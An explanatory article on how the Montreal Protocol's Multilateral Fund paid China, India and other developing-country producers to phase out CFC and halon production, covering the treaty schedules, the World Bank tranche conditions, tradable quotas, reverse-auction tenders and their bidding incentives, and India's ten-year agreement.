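# Paying producers to close capacity: CFC and halon production agreements in developing countries

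## Why were factories in developing countries paid to stop making CFCs and halons?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons are industrial gases that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, industrialised countries ended nearly all production by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. From 1997 the treaty's Multilateral Fund paid China, India and several smaller producers to shut their plants, through contracts known as production sector agreements. Each government accepted a limit on national production that fell each year until it reached zero. In return the Fund paid a fixed total in instalments, or tranches, and released each one after a check that the country had met the previous target.

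Manufacturers in industrialised countries closed because the law required it, and the Fund paid them nothing. The case for paying producers in developing countries was both moral and practical. The practical argument was that by the mid-1990s the growth in output was coming from developing countries, and the projects the Fund had financed until then had not slowed it.

### What the treaty limits

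CFCs had many uses. *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (Kelly 2004), an evaluation for the World Bank, lists foams, aerosols, refrigeration, air conditioning and sterilisation for CFC-12, much the same uses for CFC-11, and solvents for CFC-113. Halons were used in fire extinguishers. All these chemicals drift up to the stratosphere and break apart, CFCs releasing chlorine and halons releasing bromine, and both elements destroy ozone. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland worked out how chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone in 1974. Governments agreed on a framework convention without binding limits in 1985 and drew up the Montreal Protocol in 1987, after scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole. Later amendments raised the number of controlled chemicals, known as ozone-depleting substances (ODS), to 96.

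Some of these gases destroy far more ozone per tonne than others, so the treaty weights each by its ozone depletion potential (ODP), an estimate of the ozone that a tonne destroys over its whole life in the atmosphere, relative to a tonne of CFC-11. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A* lists official values of 1.0 for CFC-11 and CFC-12, 0.8 for CFC-113, 3.0 for halon 1211 and 10.0 for halon 1301. Tonnes multiplied by ODP give ODP tonnes, so a plant that makes 1,000 tonnes of halon 1211 a year counts for 3,000 ODP tonnes, as much as one that makes 3,000 tonnes of CFC-11. The treaty sets separate caps on a country's total ODP tonnes of CFCs and of halons. A country can therefore swap CFC-11 for CFC-12 under the same cap, but cutting halons does not allow it more CFCs.

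The *Montreal Protocol* caps production and consumption separately. Article 1 defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports none and exports 60 has consumed 40. With this definition, governments don't have to track gas into individual refrigerators. The caps exclude feedstock, which is gas that a plant turns into another chemical.

The dates differ between the two groups of countries, as the Ozone Secretariat summarises them in its handbook of the treaty:

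| | Industrialised countries | Article 5 countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFC baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| CFC freeze | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| CFC cuts | 75% in 1994 | 50% in 2005, 85% in 2007 |
| CFCs at zero | 1996 | 2010 |
| Halon baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Halon freeze | 1992 | 2002 |
| Halon cuts | None before zero | 50% in 2005 |
| Halons at zero | 1994 | 2010 |

An Article 5 country is a developing country that uses less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* lets such a country delay its compliance by ten years. Because the limit is per person, populous countries can use large amounts and still qualify. China was the world's largest producer and consumer, but the some 87,600 tonnes it used in 1997 came to roughly 70 grams for each of its about 1.2 billion people, well under the limit.

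According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* for 1995, developing countries could count their ten-year delay from the schedule that the parties had adopted in London in 1990. Industrialised countries had meanwhile brought their own deadlines forward, so the two end dates were 14 years apart for CFCs and 16 for halons. During those years, a factory in China or India could lawfully make these chemicals while its old competitors in industrialised countries could not.

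### The Fund and what it pays for

The 1987 treaty gave developing countries no dependable source of money until the parties added one in London in June 1990. Under Article 10 of the amended treaty, the Multilateral Fund covers "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance for Article 5 countries, as grants or on easy terms, in addition to other aid. Industrialised countries contribute on the scale the United Nations uses for its own dues and refill the Fund every three years. By 2004, Kelly reports, the Fund had approved US$1.48 billion for some 4,300 projects and activities in 134 countries.

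An Executive Committee of seven industrialised and seven developing countries decides how to spend the money. It sets the rules on what qualifies, approves each project and monitors the results. If the parties as a whole cannot reach consensus on a decision about the Fund, it needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can pass a policy alone.

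The Committee does not run projects itself. According to the Multilateral Fund, four implementing agencies run most of them: the World Bank, UNEP, the United Nations Development Programme and the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. Donors may also spend up to a fifth of their contributions directly on eligible projects in countries of their choice. A small secretariat in Montreal handles the daily work, and UNEP is the treasurer.

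Incremental cost is the difference between what a country spends to phase out a chemical and what it would have spent to get the same service by continuing to use it. For a refrigerator maker, this means the cost of new equipment, retraining, patent fees and, for a transition period, more expensive raw materials, less any savings from the new process. A chemical plant that closes buys no equipment, but the parties' list of eligible costs, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, also includes the "premature retirement or enforced idleness" of productive capacity, provided that no new or converted capacity replaces it and subject to any cut-off dates set by the Executive Committee. This entry allowed the Fund to pay for closure by compensating a plant for the income it would have earned if it had stayed open.

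### Why converting the users was not enough

In 1991 China imported 40 per cent of the CFCs and 10 per cent of the halons it consumed, according to *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Zhao and Ortolano, 2003). As domestic output grew, imports fell to 5 per cent of CFC consumption by 1997, and the country became a net exporter of halons. By then it accounted for 34 per cent of the world's ODS production and 30 per cent of consumption. Its exports went mainly to South-East Asia and rose after industrialised countries closed their plants.

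China's share rose partly because output in the rest of the world was collapsing, but Chinese output and use also grew in absolute terms. According to the World Bank (2014), China's ODS consumption grew by over 12 per cent a year from 1986 to 1997, when Chinese factories were making about 95,800 tonnes. Refrigerators, foams and fire protection were among the country's fastest growing industries. India was in a similar position on a smaller scale. Kelly cites an estimate that it made around 16 per cent of the world's ODS and in 1998 exported some 60 per cent of what it made. Demand in other developing countries was rising too. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report Of The Ninth Meeting Of The Parties* records a speaker telling delegates in 1997 that consumption had doubled in some developing countries in recent years, with only 21 months to go before the CFC freeze.

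The treaty's baseline gave China an incentive to increase production. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* for 1997 set a developing country's production baseline at its 1995–97 average, or at 0.3 kilograms per head if that was lower. For China the per-head limit would have been about 360,000 tonnes, far more than its factories made, so it never applied. Every extra tonne that China produced in those three years therefore raised the ceiling it would face from 1999. Zhao and Ortolano, who draw on interviews with Chinese officials, do not mention this as a motive for the growth in production.

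Until the late 1990s the Fund mostly worked one enterprise at a time. A foam or refrigerator manufacturer applied, an agency reviewed the proposal, and the Fund paid for the switch to another chemical. But a CFC plant that lost one customer could look for another, and in China new customers were easy to find. The World Bank reported that profits from ODS production were growing there and that substitutes could not compete, because of safety concerns or a shortage of suppliers. The Bank's third ODS project in China paid individual companies in this way, and the Bank later judged the method slow and costly, with no control over national output.

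There were also too many users to reach one by one. More than 1,000 small foam manufacturers, many belonging to townships or villages, received no money from the Fund, and many had never heard of it or of the need to cut CFCs. The foam sector's consumption kept rising from 1991 to 1997. Production would have ended by itself once every user had converted, but that would have required finding them all. Chemical plants are much easier to find, and when China ended production in 2007, it had only six CFC plants left to close.

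Ordinary regulation was not enough to stop production. Chinese agencies had issued about 30 policies and regulations on ozone-depleting substances before 1997, but these were mostly circulars, which rank lowest in China's legal hierarchy. Most of them restricted new enterprises and exempted existing ones, and they generally carried no penalties. The local environmental bureaus that enforce pollution rules were not involved.

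China's country programme, the national plan that every applicant to the Fund has to submit, set voluntary targets for 1996. By the government's own figures, production that year exceeded its target by 94 per cent and consumption by 65 per cent. Neither breached the treaty, whose limits on China began only with a freeze in 1999. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because before 1997 the industrial ministries supplied the data, often late and often wrong, and they had a reason to overstate consumption, since higher figures could bring more money from the Fund. Still, production at nearly twice the planned level is consistent with the Bank's growth rates.

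### From single projects to a plan for the whole sector

In 1995 the Fund's secretariat proposed changing the unit of payment to an entire industry, such as halon production. Under this sector approach, a government draws up one plan for the industry, with a reduction target for every year. The Executive Committee commits to the plan's total incremental cost and pays it in yearly installments as long as the country meets its targets.

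Donors liked that the target was now a national total. If one factory closed and another raised its output to take the customers, the country would exceed its limit and put its next payment at risk. Within a plan, the Chinese authorities could also hold tenders in which factories competed to close at the lowest price. Zhao and Ortolano credit these tenders with making the approach cheaper than funding projects individually.

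The Chinese government had its own reasons. Officials worried that rich countries would stop paying once interest in the ozone layer faded, and in December 1994 the Fund had been nearly US$10 million short of the money needed for projects that already qualified. A plan covering a whole sector offered steadier funding, though still paid in annual instalments. It also let the government control who received the money. The office that ran the ozone programme, inside the National Environmental Protection Agency, had gained staff and status through its work with the Fund. Zhao and Ortolano consider the wish to keep that position one of the office's real but unstated motives.

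China began with halons in 1998 and moved on to CFCs in 1999. According to the World Bank, the project's implementing agency, halons came first because of their high ozone depletion potential (ODP). Each tonne of halon 1211 that a factory stopped producing counted three times as much as a tonne of CFC-11.

These first deals went ahead before the general rules were finished. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/15*, the parties asked the Executive Committee in 1997 to speed up its guidelines for funding the production sector, and declared that paying for closure and paying for the manufacture of substitutes were equally important. They repeated the request a year later in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/17*. By then they had another reason for urgency. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that almost 41,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride (CTC) escaped into the atmosphere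 in 1996, about 70 per cent of it through its use in making CFCs. CTC is the raw material for CFC-11 and CFC-12 and is itself an ODS. Closing a CFC plant would cut emissions of both CFCs and CTC, while converting a refrigerator factory would do little about CTC unless the CFC plant supplying it also made less.

### Was it fair to pay them?

Article 10 reserves the Fund's money for Article 5 countries, so chemical companies in industrialised countries could not claim compensation from it. The treaty did let them keep making limited quantities of CFCs and halons for the "basic domestic needs" of developing countries, an allowance that shrank in steps and ended in 2010.

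Kelly traces the principle of common but differentiated responsibility to the Montreal negotiations. Under this principle, every country must help protect the ozone layer, but those that contributed little to the problem carry a smaller share of the burden. China and India pushed hard for developing countries to be treated this way. They argued that rich countries had done most of the harm and should bear most of the cost, and that their governments had to deal with poverty and disease first. In 1989 Chinese delegates proposed an international fund, and the ministries in Beijing agreed that China would not sign until the treaty promised money and technology. China ratified in June 1991, a year after the parties created the Fund.

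Bargaining power mattered at least as much as principle. China was the largest producer of ozone-depleting substances in the developing world and could expand production quickly, which would have undone much of what industrialised countries achieved by closing their own plants. But the treaty bars trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products containing them. China's Ministry of Light Industry wanted to join for that reason, since its refrigerator makers hoped to export. China might therefore have joined eventually without the money. However, the Ministry of Chemical Industry feared for factories that had mostly just opened, and the State Planning Commission opposed joining at first because it thought the country lacked the money and the technology. Zhao and Ortolano conclude that the Fund was the main incentive.

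These arguments do not fully answer the objection that payment rewards polluters. Low past emissions are a reason to help a country, but they do not explain why the owner of a chemical plant should be paid to close it, especially one built after scientists had published their warnings. A firm that had never made CFCs got nothing from a closure scheme, while a firm with a great deal of capacity stood to get the most. Owners who expect to be bought out also have a reason to build more capacity, or at least to keep an old plant running until the money arrives.

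The Fund's rules partly address this. The Executive Committee can refuse to pay for capacity added after a cut-off date. Kelly notes that the incremental cost method also assumes that a private firm paid to phase out a chemical ends up neither richer nor poorer. If so, the payment only covers the firm's loss. Manufacturers in industrialised countries had to absorb the same kind of loss themselves, so the two groups are still treated differently, and the justification for this is the argument about countries. Given how China enforced its ODS rules before 1997, the factories would probably have kept running for some years more if the Fund had refused to pay, and their owners would have collected the profits.

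Whether the payments matched the firms' losses depends on how accurately anyone could estimate the profits a closed plant would have made. The owners were best placed to know, but they gained from a high estimate.

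## How did China close its halon and CFC plants?

The Chinese government gave each producer a yearly production quota and reduced the total every year. It also held a yearly tender in which plants named their price for closing, and used the Fund's money to pay for the cheapest offers. Halon producers entered this system in 1998 and CFC producers in 1999. By July 2007 only one CFC plant was still running, to supply makers of asthma inhalers.

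The tender also helped officials, who knew less than the owners did about the plants' profits. Because the plants had to compete for the money, officials did not have to estimate what each one would have earned.

### The contract with the World Bank

The Executive Committee paid the World Bank as trustee, the Bank paid the Chinese government, and the government paid the firms. The *Ozone Projects Trust Fund Grant Agreement*, which China and the Bank signed in Beijing on 5 December 1997, sets out how China would receive the money and pass it on. It made up to US$100 million available for work due to finish by the end of 2010. The agreement covered halons first and allowed CFC production and the industries that used CFCs to be added later. The Bank had to pay China only what it had already received from the Committee.

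The National Environmental Protection Agency drew up a multi-year plan for each industry, and then a programme for each year. The yearly programme had to contain a starting figure, a reduction target, a sum of money, the regulations the government would bring in, and the action it would take at individual enterprises. The Bank and the Executive Committee both had to approve it.

The contract could take effect only after the Bank and the Committee had approved the opening halon programme and China had adopted a manual of procedures and a regulation on halon production quotas that the Bank found acceptable. The contract allowed 90 days for these steps. The quota regulation mattered most, because without it the Fund could have paid one halon plant to close while another added a shift to serve the closed plant's customers. China's earlier rules on these chemicals had mostly exempted existing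 firms, but now the government had to limit existing producers before it received any money.

The Bank then released most of each year's money in three tranches:

| Share of the year's money | What China had to show first |
|---|---|
| 50% | An approved programme, and output in the previous year within its target (or, after nine months, no more than 80% of that target) |
| 30% | Output for the whole previous year within its target, signed contracts with firms that covered this year's cut, and a progress report |
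| 20% | Another progress report, and an independent audit of the previous year's programme |

An industry in its first year was exempt from the tests on the previous year, since it had no earlier target to meet.

The nine-month test let China draw money before the year ended, but it was loose. An industry that used 80 per cent of its limit by the end of September and kept producing at the same rate would finish the year nearly 7 per cent over the limit. The Bank would catch this when it reviewed the full year, before releasing the next 30 per cent.

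Under these terms the Bank could pay out a year's entire sum before anyone had audited that year. If China missed a target, it would lose the following year's money. This was a serious threat until the final year, when the Bank had nothing left to withhold unless the manual or that year's programme added conditions.

The second tranche also left China with the risk that closures would cost more than planned. The programme fixed both the money and the cut in output, and the Bank would not release the 30 per cent until signed contracts covered the full cut. If firms asked for more than officials had expected, the government had to bargain them down, find the difference elsewhere or go without the tranche.

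### Quotas that firms could sell

The production quotas determined how much gas China made. According to Zhao and Ortolano, the government issued a total quota for CFCs and reduced it each year in line with the phase-out plan. A firm could use its share, or sell it to another CFC producer or the government.

Trading quotas lets production move to the plants that earn most from it. Suppose two plants each hold a quota of 800 tonnes, and the older one earns 2 yuan per kilogram while the newer one earns 6. The newer plant would pay up to 6 yuan for the right to make one more kilogram, and the older plant would accept anything above 2. If they agree on 4, the older plant sells its whole quota for 3.2 million yuan, twice what it would have earned by running, and the newer plant makes 1,600 tonnes. National output is unchanged, and the older plant stops producing without any payment from the Fund.

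If a plant sells its quota to the government instead, and officials cancel it, national output falls by that amount. Zhao and Ortolano give no count of sales of either kind, so it is unclear how many plants left the industry by selling quotas and how many left through the tenders.

The quotas also affected how much owners would ask for closing a plant. A falling total makes the gas scarcer, which tends to raise its price and the profit on each kilogram that remains legal, so owners want more. But every owner also knew that the quota would reach zero by 2010. An owner loses much more by closing a plant with ten years of production left than one with three, so a plant lost value while its owner held out for a better price.

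### How the tenders worked

Zhao and Ortolano describe the voluntary tender for halon producers. Each year a producer could offer to close all or part of its production, at a price in yuan per kilogram of ODP. Officials ranked the offers from lowest to highest price and accepted them in that order until they had committed the year's money. They paid each winner its asking price, and the winner closed or converted its production line. In its 2014 account of the project, the World Bank adds that firms had to submit a cost breakdown with their offers.

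Pricing by ODP made it possible to compare plants that made different gases. An offer of 10 yuan per kilogram of ODP equals 30 yuan per kilogram of halon 1211, which has an ODP of 3, and 100 yuan per kilogram of halon 1301, which has an ODP of 10.

Suppose that officials have 60 million yuan to spend and that four plants make offers:

| Plant | Offer (yuan per kg of ODP) | Output to close (ODP tonnes) | Cost (million yuan) | Running total (million yuan) |
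|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 2,000 | 24 | 34 |
| C | 15 | 1,500 | 22.5 | 56.5 |
| D | 20 | 3,000 | 60 | 116.5 |

Plants A, B and C win, closing 4,500 ODP tonnes for 56.5 million yuan, or about 12.6 yuan per kilogram on average. Closing D would take another 60 million yuan, but only 3.5 million is left. Since plants could offer to close in part, officials might use the remainder to buy 175 tonnes from D, if D would sell that little. Otherwise D keeps producing within its quota and can bid again the next year.

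Paying each winner its own price appears to cost less than paying them all the same price. To attract A, B and C with a single price, officials would have had to offer everyone 15 yuan, for a total of 67.5 million yuan. The tender saves 11 million yuan on the same closures, provided the plants would have made the same offers under both systems.

### Did plants bid what closure really cost them?

A firm gains from winning only if it bids more than its cost, because a payment equal to its cost just covers its loss. Zhao and Ortolano are therefore only partly right to argue that competition gives firms an incentive to bid close to their true estimates of cost.

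Suppose closing costs plant A 10 yuan per kilogram, and A expects C to bid 15. A can ask for 14.90, still win ahead of C, and gain 4.9 million yuan. After paying A and B, officials then have 21.1 million left, which is less than C wants for its whole output. If B also raises its offer to 14.90, the two plants receive 44.7 million for closures that cost them 34 million. The remaining 15.3 million closes 1,020 tonnes at C, so the year's total falls from 4,500 ODP tonnes to 4,020. If C will close only in full, the total is 3,000.

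C could gain in the same way. With A and B bidding 10 and 12, officials would have 26 million yuan left for C's 1,500 tonnes. C could therefore ask for as much as 17.3 yuan a kilogram and still win, because D is asking for 20.

In practice a plant does not know what the others will bid, and this is where competition helps. A plant has to weigh a larger gain against a smaller chance of winning:

expected gain = (bid − cost) × quantity × chance of winning

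Suppose A thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning at 12 yuan, 60 per cent at 14 and 20 per cent at 16. Its expected gain is then 1.8 million yuan at 12, 2.4 million at 14 and 1.2 million at 16, so the best of these bids is 14, which is 40 per cent above its cost of 10. If more plants enter and the chance of winning at 14 drops to 30 per cent, A does better by bidding 12. More rivals push bids closer to cost, but bids always stay above it.

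The annual tenders had few bidders. Going by the figures in a World Bank (2007) announcement, China had 37 CFC and halon plants in all, including those already closed, and these were divided among different sector plans. The number of bidders also fell each year as winners left. Firms that learned the previous year's winning prices could bid just below the highest price they expected to be accepted. The cost breakdowns were one way for officials to spot an inflated bid, but the firms wrote the breakdowns themselves.

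Officials could have given plants little reason to inflate their bids by paying every winner the lowest losing bid instead of its own. A plant's bid would then determine whether it won, but not how much it received. With the four offers above, A and B would each receive C's price of 15 yuan, and officials would spend 45 million yuan to close 3,000 tonnes. Adding C would mean paying all three plants D's price of 20 yuan, or 90 million yuan in total. In this example, this auction would close no more capacity than the one that encourages inflated bids, and might close much less.

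Zhao and Ortolano probably overstate how much the tenders revealed about firms' costs. But their broader claim, that tenders cut emissions more cheaply than the old system of separate projects, can hold even if every firm bids too high, because under the old system a firm submitted its costs to an agency and no other firm could undercut it.

Another weakness of using tenders alone is that the plants asking for the least money are likely to be the least profitable, and some would have closed soon anyway. If China had used only tenders, the Fund might have spent much of its money on closures that were about to happen without payment. The quotas protected the ozone layer from this problem, because the limit on national output fell by the same amount whichever plant closed, but they did not stop the Fund from paying for such closures.

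China could have cut every quota to zero without paying anyone. One explanation for why it used tenders instead is that the government had made its cooperation conditional on payment. Another is that its rules had not worked well before 1997. A plant that has sold its right to produce, at a price it chose, has less reason to produce in secret than one that has lost that right without payment. The Fund was in effect paying producers to accept a limit that the state might have struggled to enforce.

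### What happened to output

In 1997 Chinese factories made 50,351 ODP tonnes of CFCs and about 41,210 ODP tonnes of halons, according to the World Bank's project record, *CN ODS IV PHASE OUT PRJ*. Halon 1211 accounted for 34,932 ODP tonnes of the halons and halon 1301 for 6,280. The halons weighed only about 12,000 tonnes, roughly a quarter as much as the CFCs, but their potential to damage ozone was more than four fifths that of the CFCs. Closing a fairly small industry therefore brought a very large reduction in ODP tonnes.

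China cut halons faster than CFCs. Zhao and Ortolano report that by 1998 it had already met the halon freeze due in 2002. In 1999 halon production and consumption were both about 44 per cent below their 1995–97 averages, close to the 50 per cent cut that the treaty required by 2005. That year, the first of the CFC plan, CFC production was slightly below the freeze level and CFC consumption was about 17 per cent below it.

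Zhao and Ortolano attribute much of this fall to the quotas and tenders, but enforcement also improved at about the same time, and that alone might have reduced output. From 1997 the environment agency had local environmental bureaus inspect factories and check the figures that firms reported. In 1998 it set up special teams for halons and CFC production, with staff from the industrial ministries.

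The timing is some evidence that the sector plans had an effect separate from that of the local bureaus' new duties. Those duties covered both CFCs and halons, yet halon output dropped in 1998, when the halon plan introduced quotas and tenders, while CFC output was still rising. CFC production peaked that year at 55,000 tonnes, according to the World Bank's 2007 announcement, and fell in 1999, when the CFC plan brought in its own quotas and tenders. The comparison covers only two industries, which differed in other ways, but it is better evidence than the fall in either one alone.

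The 44 per cent fall may be somewhat overstated, because it compares 1999 with an average that includes 1995 and 1996, when the industrial ministries may have reported too much consumption. The claim that projects under the new approach finished on time, while the older ones usually ran late, also needs some caution. Zhao and Ortolano take it from a newsletter that the environment agency published in July 1999, when the halon plan was less than two years old and the CFC plan had barely begun.

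In its final review of the figures, in May 2013, the Bank recorded no production of CFCs or halons. Output of CTC, the raw material for the main CFCs, had fallen from 61,332 ODP tonnes in 2001 to under 259, and what remained was for uses that the treaty's parties had permitted. When the project ended, the Bank rated its outcome highly satisfactory and the risk to its results negligible. Around the same time, monitoring stations began to detect rising concentrations of CFC-11, which proved to come largely from illegal production in China.

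### The last plants close early

The treaty allowed China to make some CFCs until 2010, but the government stopped production on 1 July 2007, two and a half years early. The World Bank (2013) gives the gap as "nearly three years". According to Zhao and Ortolano, Chinese officials had long favoured finishing before the deadlines, partly because they expected an early phase-out to cost less in the end. The World Bank's 2014 account lists an accelerated phase-out of CFCs and halons among the ten sector plans the Bank supported, so the early finish had its own funding.

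The final step relied on a ban as well as payment. Oneindia (2007) reported on 27 June that the government had banned CFC production from 1 July except for exempted uses, had told firms to demolish their equipment by 15 August and had threatened to punish offenders. The tenders had been voluntary, and a plant that lost one could keep producing, but after 1 July only the plant that supplied inhaler makers could legally do so.

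The Bank's accounts differ on how many plants closed on 1 July 2007. The announcement issued that day says that five of the six remaining plants shut, and that remaining output would be about 550 tonnes a year, all for inhalers that treat asthma and similar lung diseases. The 2014 account says that China closed its last six. The 2007 announcement is more likely to be right about that day, because it explains what the sixth plant was for. Production for inhalers later stopped too, and by 2013 the Bank recorded that inhaler makers were using up a stockpile until regulators approved new formulas.

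The 2007 announcement compares the 550 tonnes with the 55,000 tonnes of 1998, which exaggerates the day's importance. The treaty already required China to be 85 per cent below its baseline in 2007, so most of the fall had happened earlier, through quotas and tenders. If 1997 output is used as the baseline, the treaty would have let China make about 7,500 ODP tonnes a year until 2010. Finishing two and a half years early therefore prevented at most about 19,000 ODP tonnes of production, less than five months of output at the 1997 rate.

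Halon production had mostly ended by then. The end date for halon 1211 in the Bank's project record is 1 January 2006. According to the 2007 announcement, China had recently stopped making halon for any use that would release the gas into the air. It could still make halon as feedstock.

Closing the plants was easier because many users had already switched. The Bank ran plans for the main users alongside the production plans. CFC use had to end in car air conditioners by January 2002 and in new commercial refrigeration equipment by January 2006. But foam makers, who used 12,071 ODP tonnes of CFC-11 in 2001, had until January 2008, six months after the plants shut. Any that had not converted by July 2007 had to rely on stocks, imports or illegal suppliers. At the closing ceremony, Zhang Lijun, a vice minister at the environment agency, warned industry and consumers in China and the rest of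 the region to prepare for much smaller supplies. India and South Korea were now the region's largest producers, with about 15,000 tonnes between them.

### What became of the firms and their workers

China had closed 31 CFC and halon factories before 1 July 2007, and it closed five more that day. Owners received the price they had bid, so those with the weakest plants probably received the least per tonne. Some firms converted a production line to another product and stayed in business. The tenders let a firm close one line and keep others, which suited large chemical companies better than firms that made a single gas.

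Much less is known about the workers. In its 2007 announcement, the World Bank did not name the companies or say how many jobs were lost, and Zhao and Ortolano do not discuss the subject. The 1997 contract did not reserve any money for workers. It allowed spending on reductions in output, management fees, consultants, and training for government departments and the agencies running the project. A firm could include expected severance pay in its bid, but a higher bid was more likely to lose, so the tenders gave firms a reason to spend as little as possible on the people they laid off.

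### What the whole project cost

The Bank's project record gives a total of US$350 million, while its 2014 account gives US$440 million in grants from the Multilateral Fund. Both are far above the US$100 million ceiling in the 1997 contract, which covered only the beginning of the work. The project record may leave out money that the Fund added later, but the Bank does not reconcile the two figures. A cost per tonne based on the larger total would be about a quarter higher.

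Both figures include more than the cost of closing the CFC and halon plants. They also cover converting foam, refrigeration and other users, and ending CTC production. According to the Bank's 2013 statement, its work with China phased out over 219,000 tonnes. The 2014 account gives more than 100,000 tonnes of production and 110,000 tonnes of consumption, which together come close to that number. If the 219,000 tonnes is the sum of the two, it counts twice any tonne that was both made and used in China.

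## What did India, Latin American producers and Russia agree to?

In 1999 India agreed to cut its CFC output in steps to zero in 2010, in return for US$82 million from the Multilateral Fund. China was paying plants to leave the industry, whereas India kept its four producers in business and paid them to make less each year. Mexico, Venezuela and Argentina later accepted smaller sums to stop production. Russia could not draw on the Fund because the treaty classed it as an industrialised country, so ten governments and the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, raised separate money to close its plants.

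### India's ten-year agreement

The Executive Committee approved funding for India at a meeting in Beijing in late 1999. The sum was about a third of what India had first asked for. Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000) names the four firms that would benefit as SRF, Navin Fluorine, Gujarat Fluorochemicals and Chemplast. Trellis' *CFC Manufacturers in India Increase Efforts To Save Ozone Layer* lists Mafatlal Industries instead of Navin Fluorine, which belonged to the Mafatlal group.

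A government statement, reproduced in edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*, put India's 1999 CFC output at no more than 22,588 tonnes. The World Bank, which also handled China's agreement, would compensate the firms for keeping within yearly limits that fell from that level to zero. The firms would not receive the whole sum, because it also covered a technical assistance programme, according to Down To Earth's *CFC phase out* (2000).

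Down To Earth reported the following timetable:

| When | Payment (US$ million) | Running total (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 12 | 12 |
| Over the next two years | 22 | 34 |
| Each year from 2002 to 2009 | 6 | 82 by the end |

India would receive 41 per cent of the money before 2002 and 63 per cent by the end of 2004. Until 2005 the treaty required only a freeze from developing countries, so most of the money was due before the treaty required India to make any cuts. From 2002 the payments were equal each year, so the Fund could still withhold US$6 million in 2009, when the firms had little output left to give up. This gave India a reason to keep to the ceilings until nearly the end.

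China had dozens of plants and could make them bid against each other. India's four producers would have competed only weakly, which may be why India did not use tenders, though none of these accounts gives a reason. Keeping every firm in business also raised production costs. By 2007 the treaty allowed a developing country only 15 per cent of its baseline. If India's baseline was close to its 1999 output, that left about 3,400 tonnes, or 850 tonnes for each firm on an equal split. One plant could have made the whole amount more cheaply than four plants running far below capacity. Letting the firms trade quotas would have solved this, as it could in China. The World Bank's *India* (2001), a notice of its project there, lists production quotas and an independent audit among its subjects, but that does not show whether the firms could sell their quotas to each other.

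### How the firms might have divided the money

Neither edie nor Down To Earth reports how the money was divided among the firms. The US$82 million comes to about US$3.63 for each kilogram India made in 1999. If it was divided in proportion to output, the simplest rule, a firm that made 5,000 tonnes would have received about US$18 million over ten years, less its share of the technical assistance. China agreed to US$150 million for about 50,000 tonnes, or US$3 per kilogram, and Down To Earth cites analysts who thought India had done well by comparison.

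Paying firms in proportion to their base-year output favours whichever firm expanded most before that year. It also gives an old plant with thin profits as much per kilogram as a modern one, although the old plant loses less by stopping production. China's tenders partly solved the second problem, because the owner of such a plant could bid for less.

It is also unclear what the firms did with the money. Down To Earth expected them to spend it on developing substitutes, but the government statement describes it as compensation for staying under the ceilings.

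The agreement phased out production gradually, so the plants kept running for years after the first payment. Around 2002, with up to eight years of production left, the four firms promised UNEP and the Indian government that they would introduce cleaner technology at their sites. Trellis reports that UNEP hoped this would also help reduce CFC smuggling in South and South-East Asia. A plant that can still legally make CFCs is harder to police than a closed one, because inspectors have to find out how much it made and where the gas went.

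### Plants that could switch to another gas

Some of the Indian plants were swing plants, which could make either CFCs or HCFC-22, a refrigerant with about a twentieth of the ozone depletion potential of CFC-12. The two processes are similar, so an operator can switch products by changing the raw material and the operating conditions. Hydrogen fluoride reacts with CTC to give CFC-11 and CFC-12, and with chloroform to give HCFC-22.

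The owner of a swing plant who gave up CFCs could also legally keep making HCFC-22 for three decades. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2010) gives the timetable for developing countries as a freeze on HCFCs in 2013, followed by staged cuts to zero in 2040.

Whether a plant can switch to HCFC-22 affects how much its owner loses by ending CFC production. Suppose a plant earns 60 cents on a kilogram of CFC-12 and 40 cents on a kilogram of HCFC-22. If it can switch and sell all the HCFC-22 it makes, it loses 20 cents a kilogram. If it cannot switch, it loses the full 60 cents. Under the incremental cost principle, a plant that can switch should receive a third as much as one that cannot. A payment based only on CFC output would overcompensate the plant that can switch.

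India's swing plants could make both CFCs and HCFC-22. If India had ordered them demolished, as China did with its CFC equipment in 2007, it would also have destroyed a lawful HCFC-22 business, and the payers would presumably have had to compensate for that. The alternative is to leave the reactor standing and check what goes into it. This costs less at first, but the plant can go back to making CFCs whenever the checks stop, so someone has to keep checking for as long as anyone will buy CFCs.

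The Fund also risked paying twice for the same plant, because a firm that had taken money to stop making CFCs in a swing reactor might ask for more to stop making HCFC-22 in it. By 2010 the Executive Committee was drafting rules for HCFC production and had asked countries that were ready to phase it out to submit data on their plants, but its sub-group on production had still not agreed on the rules in July. In 2000 the Indian government had described the US$82 million as all the Fund would pay India to end production of ozone-depleting substances, but within ten years the Fund had paid it more.

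### Ending production early, in 2008

In April 2008 the Executive Committee approved in principle US$3.17 million on top of the 1999 agreement for India to stop making CFCs by 1 August that year, 17 months ahead of schedule.

If India's baseline was close to its 1999 output, the treaty would have let it make at most about 4,800 tonnes during those 17 months. In that case, the Fund paid at least 66 cents for each kilogram that India did not make. It paid more per kilogram if India's own ceilings for those years were below the treaty's.

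According to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2008), the World Bank submitted a draft agreement to the Committee's July meeting, then withdrew it because the Indian government wanted more time to study the text. The Committee approved a revised version in November, three months after production was due to end. If the firms stopped on time, they did so with only a promise in principle.

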